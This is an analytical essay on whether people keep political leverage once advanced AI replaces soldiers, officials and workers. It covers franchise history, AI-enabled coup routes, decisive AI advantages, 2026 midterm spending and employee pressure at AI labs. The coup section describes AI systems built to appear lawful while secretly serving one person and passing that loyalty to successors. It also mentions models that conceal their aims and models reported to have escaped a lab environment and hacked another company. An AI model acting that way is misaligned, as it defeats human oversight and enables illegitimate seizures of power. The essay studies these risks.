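People who lost their leverage as workers would still have their votes, but votes alone can't remove a president who loses an election and refuses to leave. A losing president leaves because he expects soldiers, police officers and officials to stop taking his orders if he stays. Votes therefore bind leaders only as long as those leaders depend on people who might refuse to use force for them.

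### Why elites gave up power

In the nineteenth century, the small elites who ran most Western countries gave the vote to people who would then tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the elites did this to prevent revolution. They could have offered the poor money and kept power, but the poor could see that the payments would stop once the danger of revolt passed. With the vote, the poor could go on claiming a share afterwards.

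An example with invented numbers works like their model. A country has five poor people, who earn 50 a year each, and one rich person, who earns 350 and holds power. In most years the poor would gain nothing from a revolt, but occasionally a slump or a lost war gives them a real chance. A revolt would then destroy half the country's income for good and leave the rest to the poor, who would get 60 each. The rich person can instead tax all income at 40%, the highest rate people will pay without hiding income, and share the proceeds equally among all six people. Each poor person then gets 70.

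Suppose the chance to revolt comes in one year out of ten. The rich person can pay out 70 this year, but in later years the poor can expect 70 only one time in ten and 50 otherwise, an average of 52. Unless they are very impatient, they do better to revolt now and take 60 every year. If they get the vote, they set the tax and receive 70 every year, so they don't revolt, and the rich person keeps 250 instead of losing everything. But if the chance to revolt came in three years out of four, temporary payments would average 65, and the poor would accept those without the vote.

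So a frequent threat of revolt can win people money without winning them power. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, introduced a welfare state early while its rulers kept control of the government until 1919. People whose threat is about to fade have more reason to insist on lasting rights, which is also the advice in step 7 of the leverage objection.

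The historical evidence is mostly about what politicians said and did when crowds were in the streets. When the prime minister, Earl Grey, introduced Britain's reform bill in 1831, he said its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The reform of 1867 followed riots in Hyde Park the year before and raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Swedish conservatives gave way in November 1918, when workers' protests looked like the start of a revolution. Redistribution followed too, with British taxes rising from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927.

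Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that moral change was the main reason Western countries extended the vote. The ideas of Rousseau and Paine had spread across Europe by the early nineteenth century, so they can't easily explain why Sweden and Germany became democracies so much later than Britain and France. But Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values mostly explain why British women got the vote, since women's protests never seriously threatened revolution. Women's votes also made little difference to how much money was redistributed from rich to poor. This suggests that people without leverage can gain a say when those in power give up little by granting it. Whoever holds power through advanced AI would give up much more by allowing a deliberation about values that might overrule their plans.

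The part of the model that matters most for the leverage objection is its assumption that the elite can never take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that coups happen, but think it becomes harder to exclude voters once they have formed parties. But in France, where universal male suffrage followed the revolution of 1848, new restrictions took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power in a coup the next year.

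In a later book, Acemoglu and Robinson write that elites may have to create democracy when they would lose too much by using repression, and that democracy becomes secure when elites have no strong incentive to overthrow it. AI soldiers and surveillance could greatly reduce those losses, so those in power might no longer think the bargain that gave people the vote is worthwhile.

### How many supporters a ruler needs

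Acemoglu and Robinson explain what people outside the government can win from it. Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), is about the winning coalition, the supporters a ruler can't do without. In a democracy they are roughly the voters needed to win an election, while in a military dictatorship they may be a few dozen officers. The selectorate is the larger group from which the ruler could recruit supporters.

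Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend on staying in office. If he needs 1,000 supporters, he can give each $1 million, but if he needs 10 million, he can give each only $100. Those 10 million would probably gain more from roads, schools and honest courts, which also benefit everyone else. So the theory predicts that rulers with smaller coalitions provide fewer public goods. It also predicts that supporters settle for less when the ruler can easily replace them, since an officer who knows that a hundred others want his job has good reason to stay loyal.

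If loyal AI systems replaced generals and officials, the coalition a ruler depends on might shrink to a few technicians, or to nobody. The theory implies that such a ruler wouldn't need to spend anything on other people. It doesn't predict how he would choose to spend the money, so he could still be generous.

### Armies of millions

For about a century, the great powers also needed a large share of their young men as soldiers. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2012), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage collected figures on army size for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, armies had to live largely off the land they marched through, so an army of several million men would have starved. Trains could carry enough food and ammunition to supply armies of up to 10% of a country's population. Armies grew sharply after 1859, when railways first played a major part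 in a war, and shrank after 1970, as missiles became able to hit distant targets precisely. The evidence that railways made armies larger is stronger than the evidence that missiles made them smaller.

The paper tests what made armies large, not whether large armies won people political concessions. For the latter, Onorato and colleagues cite other research that links the mass wars of the twentieth century to more progressive taxes, lower top incomes and the welfare state. Alberto Alesina, Bryony Reich and Alessandro Riboni make a similar argument about earlier wars in a working paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017). They argue that when states replaced mercenaries with conscripts, elites began to provide public goods and take less for themselves so that ordinary people would accept having to fight.

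Britain, France and the United States did not take votes away when they stopped needing mass armies after 1970, which suggests that being needed as soldiers was not all that protected people's political rights. Voting rights may outlast the need that helped to produce them, or it may have been enough that governments still needed people as workers and taxpayers. These explanations lead to different expectations about AI, which might remove all of those needs at once. No country has yet stopped needing people in all these ways, so we cannot yet observe which is right.

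### Soldiers who refuse to shoot

A government with a small army still depends on whether its soldiers will fire on a crowd. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan, 2011) compared 323 nonviolent and violent campaigns from 1900 to 2006, mostly to remove a government, drive out an occupier or win independence. When the research first appeared, Common Dreams (2008) reported that 53% of the major nonviolent campaigns succeeded, about twice the rate for violent ones.

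Soldiers are an important part of their explanation. An armed rebellion gives the army a justification for shooting back and usually recruits fewer people. A large peaceful movement is more likely to include people with personal ties to the police and army. According to Levine's notes on *Why Civil Resistance Works*, security forces defected in 60% of the larger nonviolent campaigns. In a 2019 Harvard Gazette interview (*Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change*), Chenoweth listed such shifts of loyalty among the four things a successful campaign needs.

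Other researchers now dispute these findings. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reanalysed the data and found that the book misreported some results and that others changed after modest adjustments to the statistical model. They conclude that the data give no clear basis for thinking nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective, but also no evidence that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan issued corrected tables in April 2026 and released a reply in August, which Chenoweth lists in *Data Projects* as "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong". The finding about soldiers is also uncertain, as Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2026), in *Disaggregating Defection*, call the evidence that nonviolent campaigns cause more defections "limited and mixed".

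The leverage objection requires only that a government can fall when its soldiers stop obeying, which could be true even if peaceful protest were no better than violence at persuading them to stop. But this kind of leverage has been limited. In the original figures, nearly half of the major nonviolent campaigns fell short of full success, even though the rulers they faced all depended on human soldiers.

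Nonviolent revolutions later succeeded less often. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth put their success rate since 2010 at about a third. According to the encyclopedia entry *Erica Chenoweth*, movements of the 2010s did less to build coalitions before calling people onto the streets, and they used strikes less. A strike withholds something the government needs, whereas a demonstration mostly shows how many people object. If AI took over protesters' jobs, they could still demonstrate but could no longer strike.

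### Three ways to do without people who might refuse

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that people's reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power throughout history. Anyone planning a coup has so far needed human soldiers willing to take part. The paper describes three ways AI could change this. All require AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as military planning and hacking, and some also require robots that can replace soldiers.

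The simplest way for a leader to avoid depending on people who might refuse orders is to replace an institution's staff with AI systems loyal to him. Suppose an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis because a rival country is doing the same. The head of state is formally the commander-in-chief, so he insists that the robots obey him. The designers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but never settle which takes priority when the two conflict. If he orders the robots to surround parliament, they may obey. A human battalion would have included officers who asked whether the order was legal and soldiers with relatives in the crowd.

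A ruler could use loyal AI systems outside the army too. In the civil service, they would replace officials who might resign or warn the press, and they could monitor his opponents. After a coup, AI workers could keep the economy running during a general strike. Once in power, the ruler could even replace the people who had helped him, so his winning coalition might shrink to nobody.

Courts, journalists and legislators would probably object to an army that openly put one man's orders above the law, but a hidden loyalty would avoid that scrutiny. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to create one.

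1. He replaces the company's engineers with AI systems that do what he tells them.
2. He orders these systems to build a new generation that appears to follow the law but secretly serves him.
3. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors.
4. The army buys robots that run on the company's AI, tests them and finds nothing wrong.
5. He orders the robots to seize power.

At present, hiding a loyalty in a leading AI system would take a lot of technical work, and any of the engineers involved could refuse or report it. The plan removes those engineers in the first step. It also bypasses the generals, who would believe that the robots answered to them. Outside auditors might catch the deception, but perhaps not if their AI was much weaker than the company's. Researchers have already built experimental models that conceal their aims until they can act on them. Forethought judged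 in 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover.

The remaining route to seizing power is exclusive access to the most capable AI, which can work even if the army has no AI of its own. A few executives or officials could use this AI to design and build weapons without human staff who might expose the project. If the army did have robots, the group could try to hack them. It could also use AI advice in a more conventional power grab, for example to find weaknesses in a constitution. Exclusive access also deprives everyone else of the means to resist. If many groups had equally good systems, one group might use its AI to detect another's plot or defend against its attack.

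Someone could combine these methods. For example, a chief executive with sole use of the best AI could more easily keep auditors from discovering that AI systems were secretly loyal to him. He also would not need to control the whole army. According to Forethought, coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

### Whether constitutions would hold

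Established democracies rarely face revolt, yet their governments keep holding elections and obeying courts, which suggests that fear of revolution isn't the only thing that makes votes binding. Forethought argues that coups are rare in these countries because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. An officer tempted to join a plot has to guess what every other unit will do, and all her experience suggests they will side with the government. Officials comply with court rulings partly for a similar reason. These expectations can last for generations without any new threat of revolt.

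This is good evidence that a constitution can outlast the threats that produced it, but weaker evidence that it could survive if robots replaced the officers, judges and clerks who are in the habit of obeying the law. Robots that obeyed one person would not have that habit.

Developers could try to build military AI that refuses illegal orders, as a conscientious soldier does now. Forethought recommends that AI systems follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, that armies buy AI from several suppliers, and that no single person command enough AI forces to take over. But current military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. Many people would hesitate to let a machine decide whether a president's order was constitutional. A leader might also remove the safeguards on his way to power, although that would be harder if several institutions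 had to agree. He might never attempt a coup if the safeguards left him no obvious opportunity.

Governments may also decide not to automate force. Generals have reason to distrust a weapon that would obey someone else during a coup. Forethought expects armies to be cautious, but it also expects competition between countries to weaken that caution, especially in wartime. A government that kept most of its forces human would still have some protection, since a small automated force could take over only if the human units did not intervene. The strength of that protection would depend on whether those units could defeat the machines.

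Legislatures could require many of these safeguards, and for now voters can put pressure on legislatures.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 gave some indication of how strong that pressure is. Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums, used money from the AI industry to support opposing policies. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules in place of state laws. Its donors included Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wanted stricter oversight. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), a report on campaign records, found that Public First had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

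The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which appeared before two of the races involving Leading the Future were decided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

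Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Both networks spent most heavily in the primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

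In their most expensive contest, Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost his Democratic primary in June. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that in South Carolina, Leading the Future and a closely linked group put $4.8 million into Republican senator Darline Graham's campaign. She lost too, although Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. The side with more AI money lost both races.

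In an exit poll cited by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. It is less clear how much this wariness affected the results. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports exit polling in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their decision. But just before the election, HR NEWS wrote that polls did not yet show AI ranking high among the issues that decided people's votes. Democrats also did well across the country, so it is hard to separate the effect of AI from the general swing against Republicans.

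Some politicians seem to have paid more attention to voters than to donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida, but he supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear opposing voters much more than they feared the industry's spending.

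Turning that fear into law is harder. In September 2025 a Gallup poll found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if development slowed down (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). A federal law has to pass both houses of Congress and escape a presidential veto, and Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate. A well-funded group can therefore lose many races and still stop a bill. Voters also used their leverage mainly on data centres, household costs and the regulation of AI companies. The question of who should eventually decide what advanced AI is for was not a major issue in the campaign.

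## What a decisive AI advantage would be and who could gain one

Laws restrain an AI company only while someone can enforce them. Step 3 of the leverage objection is that one company or state might become too strong for anyone to stop. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this position a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages great enough for complete world domination. A decisive capability advantage is a decisive strategic advantage that comes from AI. Its holder could prevail over everyone else, even if they all cooperated.

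"All others combined" is a demanding condition. Stead and Hobbs define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist, and many people have some power in that sense. A president can overrule a mayor, but would lose if his own army, the courts and every foreign government all opposed him. The definition of a decisive advantage also concerns only what the holder could do. Bostrom treats whether they would use it to set up a single world authority as a separate question.

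### Leads that fall short of decisive

A company has a commercial lead when its AI sells better than its rivals' AI. If it gains a monopoly, it can raise prices because its customers have no other supplier, but it still depends on what they pay. It also relies on a state to enforce its contracts and protect its data centres.

Even a monopoly with an army can lack a decisive advantage over the state. In *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, a Bloomberg column on AI companies and state power, Mukunda writes that the British East India Company minted coins, collected taxes and had about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, Britain nationalised the company and took over its lands and troops.

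A military edge may also be temporary. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. In *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, Basu points out that this was the only time anyone used them in war, and that restraint took hold after the Soviet Union had the bomb too. A country with a temporary edge can do terrible harm, but the edge becomes decisive only if the country can use it to stop rivals from catching up, which the United States didn't do.

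A successful coup would not be enough by itself either, because someone who seized one country would still face all the others. 80,000 Hours notes that no single institution, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions today.

### What the holder would still need from other people

A company or state whose AI lead is more than ordinary but less than decisive may stop depending on others for some things but not for everything. It needs income, chips, energy and enough force to protect itself. It also needs recognition, meaning that other people accept its orders, contracts and property claims as valid. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political, and notes that these are often surprisingly independent. For example, a powerful FBI official may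 struggle to become rich or famous.

The table is a rough guide to how dependence might change.

| | Income | Chips and energy | Force | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with a commercial lead | Needs customers and investors | Buys from suppliers that also serve its rivals | Relies on a state's police and army | Needs permits and courts |
| Company with a monopoly on the best AI | Needs customers, but can dictate terms | Still needs suppliers | Still relies on a state | Needs the government to tolerate it |
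| State with a large AI lead | Can tax AI companies instead of wages | Needs whatever it can't make at home | Needs few soldiers, but must deter other states | Needs some cooperation from other states |
| Holder of a decisive advantage | Can produce what it wants | Can make or seize them | Can defeat everyone else with its own machines | Can do without it |

The state in the third row resembles one that Dean Ball worries about in *These Parchment Barriers*, which he wrote for a new OpenAI team that studies how free societies should adapt to AI. Ball thinks states may soon no longer need willing soldiers, most of their officials or taxes on wages.

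Such a state might still fear its rivals and import its chips, but have little need for its own citizens. So most people could lose their leverage well before anyone gained a decisive advantage. In the last row's scenario, foreign governments, chip makers and other powerful groups would lose theirs too.

Of everything the holder of a decisive AI advantage needs from others, chips may be the hardest to supply for itself, because a chip factory can't be copied in minutes the way a better AI model can. Its suppliers could still withhold something it needs until it could run the whole supply chain itself, or take it by force and keep it working.

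### AI that improves AI

In the most discussed route to a decisive advantage, one company's AI becomes good enough to do most of the research that produces better AI. The improved AI does that research faster, and the company's lead over its rivals grows. Even if rivals automate their own research a few months later, 80,000 Hours thinks the first company could secure a lasting lead if the others start far enough behind or if its first jump is large enough. It also says the process might fizzle out quickly and let the others catch up.

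The company would then have to turn its better AI into power over the physical world. It might build factories and weapons, but that takes time and is hard to hide. 80,000 Hours mentions two quicker possibilities, which it admits sound like science fiction: using superhuman strategy and persuasion to get others to hand over power, and rapidly building a secret military force. Both would require a much larger lead than winning customers would.

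### A country that outgrows the rest

A state could gain a decisive advantage without a sudden breakthrough if its economy grew much faster than everyone else's for long enough. Forethought has studied whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world.

The United States produces about 26% of world output. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* says people often discuss growth of 30% a year for an economy no longer limited by labour. If AI raised American growth to that rate while everyone else grew at 3%, the American share would pass half of world output after about four and a half years and 90% after about fourteen. At that point the rest of the world combined could probably not match the United States in an arms race.

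The weak assumption is that other countries would keep growing at 3% a year. If they reached 30% three years after the United States, its share of world output would level off at about 41%. Technology has usually spread between countries through trade, copying and theft. A leading state would have to prevent this or grow fast enough to gain a decisive advantage before other countries caught up.

If growth accelerates, a country that stays three years behind an otherwise identical one would fall further behind it in output. When both grow at a steady 30% a year, the leader's economy is 2.2 times as large as the follower's. If both later grow at a steady 100% a year, it becomes eight times as large.

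*The value of moral diversity* observes that if one country became dominant, political power might stay with all its citizens or only with its rulers. If the United States dominated and remained a democracy, about 4% of the world's people would still have a vote that counted, and the other 96% would depend on how those voters treated foreigners.

### A government and a company together

A company that tries to take power alone has to get past its own government, which has an army and can shut down its data centres. A head of government who tries alone may lack the best AI and the engineers who understand it. If the two cooperate, each supplies what the other lacks, and neither checks the other. The government could also keep the project secret and stop rival companies from competing. Their cooperation would probably increase all three risk factors that Forethought identifies for AI-enabled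 coups.

Governments and companies have merged their interests before. In the 1770s, according to Mukunda, nearly a quarter of the members of Britain's House of Commons held East India Company shares or took its money. But members of a group that large can still disagree with each other. A partnership between a few leaders of a government and a few leaders of a company is more worrying for the leverage objection, because they could use AI to replace the people below them.

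### The estimates of November 2026

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), which appeared in Forethought's newsletter and was posted on LessWrong on 26 November by its author under the name nonplus, gives probabilities for routes like these. It gives about a 23% chance that a group of fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future. Most of this comes from routes involving a head of government. The two largest are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes involving only the leaders of AI companies add up to about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

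The 23% chance applies only if superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that both conditions hold would put the chance that they hold and this outcome occurs at about 14%.

nonplus describes the numbers as wide ranges that mix gut estimates with a simple model, and the model's inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question into parts can expose inconsistent beliefs, but it can't supply data about events that have never happened. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the total, because people can check the reason behind it, which is whether governments would notice and stop a company in time.

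The estimates also measure something slightly different from step 3. A ruling party of 5,000 people could hold a decisive advantage and ignore everyone else, but the estimates count only groups of fewer than 25. A group of 20 could also come to control the future without an AI lead over all others combined, as everyone else gradually lost influence.

### Why nobody may pull away

So far no developer has kept a clear lead, and different companies have had the best model at different times. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* reported that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of AI capability, the ECI, and was three points behind on another. Mukunda also notes that no company has monopolised AI, although he thinks the companies' valuations make sense only if one does.

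Open-weight models reduce the advantage further. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by months. If that continues, many people will soon be able to do what the leading company can do today.

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and technology investor, gives an economic reason why leads don't last. In an interview, *Plural AI* (Naam, 2026), he argues for many competing AIs and says that frontier AI is not a natural monopoly. People tend to stay with an operating system because their programs and colleagues depend on it. Language models lack those ties, so almost nothing stops a customer from switching to another one. Naam thinks competition among several companies with closed models already makes a monopoly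 much less likely, and that open-weight models reduce the chance further. He also wants developers to use each other's AIs as checks on their own.

Naam compares AI to the printing press. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI declared that the Church had to keep full control over the presses, because they could spread evils as well as useful books. Luther's ideas spread across Germany in print anyway. Naam expects AI to spread power in a similar way, and he fears the people who want to restrict AI more than he fears its misuse.

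This is a good argument against a lasting commercial monopoly. It is weaker against the other routes, because low switching costs matter only while the leader is selling its best AI. A company that kept its best system to itself and used it for research or weapons would not need to keep customers. The comparison with printing is also limited, because people can read a pamphlet without owning a press but need chips every time they use AI. As *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions* points out, running even open-weight models at scale depends on hardware from a few companies. If one company had a hundred times as many chips as everyone else combined and gave away its model, everyone else together could do only about 1% as much work with it as the company could.

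### How much a four-month lead is worth

So far, AI progress has been slow enough for followers a few months behind to catch up before the leader could do much with its lead. If progress became much faster, the same lag could matter a great deal.

Suppose company A is four months ahead of company B, and both follow the same path. If the amount of useful work each company's AI can do in a day doubles every D months, A's AI can do 2^(4/D) times as much as B's.

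- If it doubles every twelve months, A can do about 1.26 times as much.
- If it doubles every month, A can do 16 times as much.

At the slower rate, B could make up for the gap by buying a quarter more chips, but at the faster rate it would need 16 times as many. Bostrom argued similarly in 2014 that one project is much more likely to gain a decisive advantage if the move to superintelligence takes days or weeks than if it takes decades.

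But a sixteenfold lead over B might not be decisive. Ten companies in B's position could together do 10/16 as much work as A, and twenty could do more than A. B is also only four months behind, so in four months it will have what A has now. To make its lead decisive, A has to use those months to do something that lasts, such as disabling its rivals' data centres or persuading its government to close them. If the weapons A needed took two years to build, its faster rate of work might help it less than it seems to.

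Some experts expect the faster kind of progress soon. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, predicts much faster gains within a year or two as AI automates AI research. His main worry is that people will lose control of the AI. That problem is outside the scope of the leverage objection, but his forecast of speed is relevant to both.

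Leaks or theft could shorten the lead. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026), Christiano says that if a company built very powerful AI and delayed using it for safety reasons, there is a good chance that the system or its underlying techniques would leak or be stolen. That would make rule by one company less likely, but it might not help ordinary people, because the most likely thief is another state with plenty of its own chips.

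Public comparisons can also understate a lead. 80,000 Hours points out that companies already use some models without releasing them, and that access could become more limited as AI grows more dangerous or competition weakens. Suppose A waits three months before releasing each model, B releases its models at once, and B's releases trail A's by one month. A's true lead is then four months. If capability doubles every month, A can do 16 times as much as B, but outsiders will think it can do only twice as much. If B waits longer than A, public comparisons will overstate A's lead instead.

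### Evidence that would separate the views

The most useful measurement would be the lag divided by the time capability takes to double. If progress becomes twice as fast and followers also catch up in half the time, the leader's advantage stays the same size, and Naam's view would hold even if progress were very fast. But if the lag stays at four months while progress speeds up, the advantage grows, and the fact that no one has stayed ahead so far becomes a poor guide to the future.

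To measure how far ahead the leading AI company is, outside evaluators would need to test the models that companies use only internally and record when each company first had them, because release dates don't cover those models. If AI remains competitive, customers should keep switching between companies and the price of a given capability should fall. If the leader stopped selling its best systems even though customers would pay a great deal for them, that would suggest it had found a more valuable use for them.

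The speed at which a lead in software turns into chips, factories and weapons also matters. If AI that does research many times faster still takes years to raise industrial output, other companies and states will have time to respond. Whether one country can gain a decisive advantage by outgrowing the rest depends on how long the others take to reach its growth rate. If growth was no faster than in the 30% example, a delay of one or two years would leave them with most of the world's output. If they were still growing at 3% after five years, the leader would already produce more than all of them together.

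## Employees of frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers, which train systems at or near the best current capability, rely on a few thousand researchers and engineers. A company that hopes to get ahead of its rivals by automating AI research still needs people to do much of that research. These employees have far more leverage than most workers do over a company that might come to hold concentrated power, and they have already used some of it.

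The best employees of frontier AI developers are extremely scarce. Competition for them in 2025 pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, as Curi reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026). An OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep top researchers. A company that loses a researcher to a rival also strengthens that rival. Staff also know what unreleased models can do and whether the company follows its own safety rules, which outsiders mostly can't check.

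An employee who objects to something can quit, refuse to work on it, speak out or organise with colleagues. Quitting and refusing withhold labour, so they are effective only while the company needs that labour. Speaking out can hurt a company even if it doesn't need the speaker, because it may alarm regulators and customers. But Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks criticism of AI companies has worked partly because the companies fear it will make hiring and keeping talented people harder. If so, speaking out will also become less effective once AI can do those people's work.

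### The revolt at OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 730 employees, nearly the whole staff, threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and Greg Brockman, according to Allwork.Space (2023). Altman returned as chief executive within five days.

Internal Tech Emails' *Directionally very bad* reproduces text messages from a later lawsuit that give some idea of how the threat came together. On 19 November Mira Murati, who was running OpenAI in Altman's absence, told him that the board didn't care if everyone quit. Late that night Altman suggested a petition saying that all the staff would leave. An hour or two later, Murati asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, to confirm that Microsoft had a job for every OpenAI employee at the same pay, and he did so that morning. The petition soon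 had nearly 500 signatures, and on the evening of 21 November Murati wrote that Altman would return with a new board. Only one of its three initial members, Adam D'Angelo, had served on the old board.

Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of a brain drain ended the dispute, and that Nadella forced the board to back down by guaranteeing jobs. His guarantee gave the staff a strong fallback, so an employee who might have hesitated to resign in protest could join the threat to leave without risking her income. The board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but that right was of little use if exercising it left the company without employees.

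The OpenAI staff revolt is the clearest demonstration of staff leverage so far, but it is an awkward precedent for anyone who wants employees to restrain a future holder of power over advanced AI. Altman, the ousted chief executive, proposed the petition, and Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, guaranteed the staff jobs. Employees trying to restrain both Altman and Microsoft could not have counted on this help. When Altman asked whether the board wanted OpenAI's technology to go to Anthropic, Murati replied, "Just not your hand on agi". By her account, the directors were trying to keep Altman from controlling very powerful AI, and they lost because of the staff's leverage.

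### A petition, a resignation and a donation

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a lab environment and hacked another company.

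The employees who signed didn't threaten any action if the government refused. They also weren't clearly opposing their employers, since OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders signed too. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the idea, Meta declined to comment, and Altman had said the day before that the industry might have to slow down. On 12 September the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace, even if it reduced growth (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026).

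The letter probably contributed to this, but the companies had also just been through a summer of alarming incidents and growing political hostility. Its more lasting effect may be on the staff. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who signed it, said it helped establish common knowledge that the industry may need ways to coordinate. Someone deciding whether to join a strike needs to know how many others would join, and a public list of names gives a first indication.

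A few days before the companies' announcements, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He warned that rushing towards AI that improves itself was gambling with everyone's lives. He said Anthropic was racing to get there first because it thought of itself as the only responsible developer, as Chivers reported in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). One resignation withholds very little labour from a company of that size, but it can make a warning more believable because the person resigning has given something up. NDTV reported that Coxon left before his equity had vested. Several colleagues still at Anthropic then publicly endorsed his concerns.

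OpenAI employees made a more specific demand in a dispute over political donations. Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, the network that opposed strict AI laws in the midterms, and it expected another $25 million from them in 2026. Many employees objected. At a tense meeting in May, some pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify the company's links to the group, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June OpenAI said publicly that no outside political group spoke for it. Ten days later Brockman told staff he had no plans to give more, which newspapers reported at the end of September.

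The reports don't mention anyone threatening to resign over the donation. In July, however, some of the staff jointly pledged over $200,000 to a super PAC on the other side of the debate, the Guardrails Alliance (Stan, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, 2026). The Guardrails Alliance attributed Brockman's decision to pressure from inside and outside OpenAI. Lovely credits the employees in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026).

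Brockman, however, seems to have had his own doubts, and said in a May interview that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. Leading the Future had expected the second payment by the end of March, so it was already late when staff confronted Lehane. Brockman wrote in his message that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the group had become. The staff's objections clearly mattered to him, but they may have settled a question he was already considering. Leading the Future could also manage without him, since it had $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

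Staff pressure may have had a larger effect on OpenAI's lobbying. Employees were unhappy that the company supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI developers from liability. Within weeks, OpenAI dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill. Employees told Curi they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state legislators. A spokesperson replied that OpenAI based its positions on what it was seeing in its technology. People close to the companies told her that executives were adapting to a political backlash and had decided it was better to shape the rules than to fight them all.

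### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They had been pressing the company to let outside experts examine its work and to keep its models' reasoning readable by people. In September an article had described a design in OpenAI's Astra model that improves performance but hides more of the model's reasoning. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its designs to an outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had set messages to disappear.

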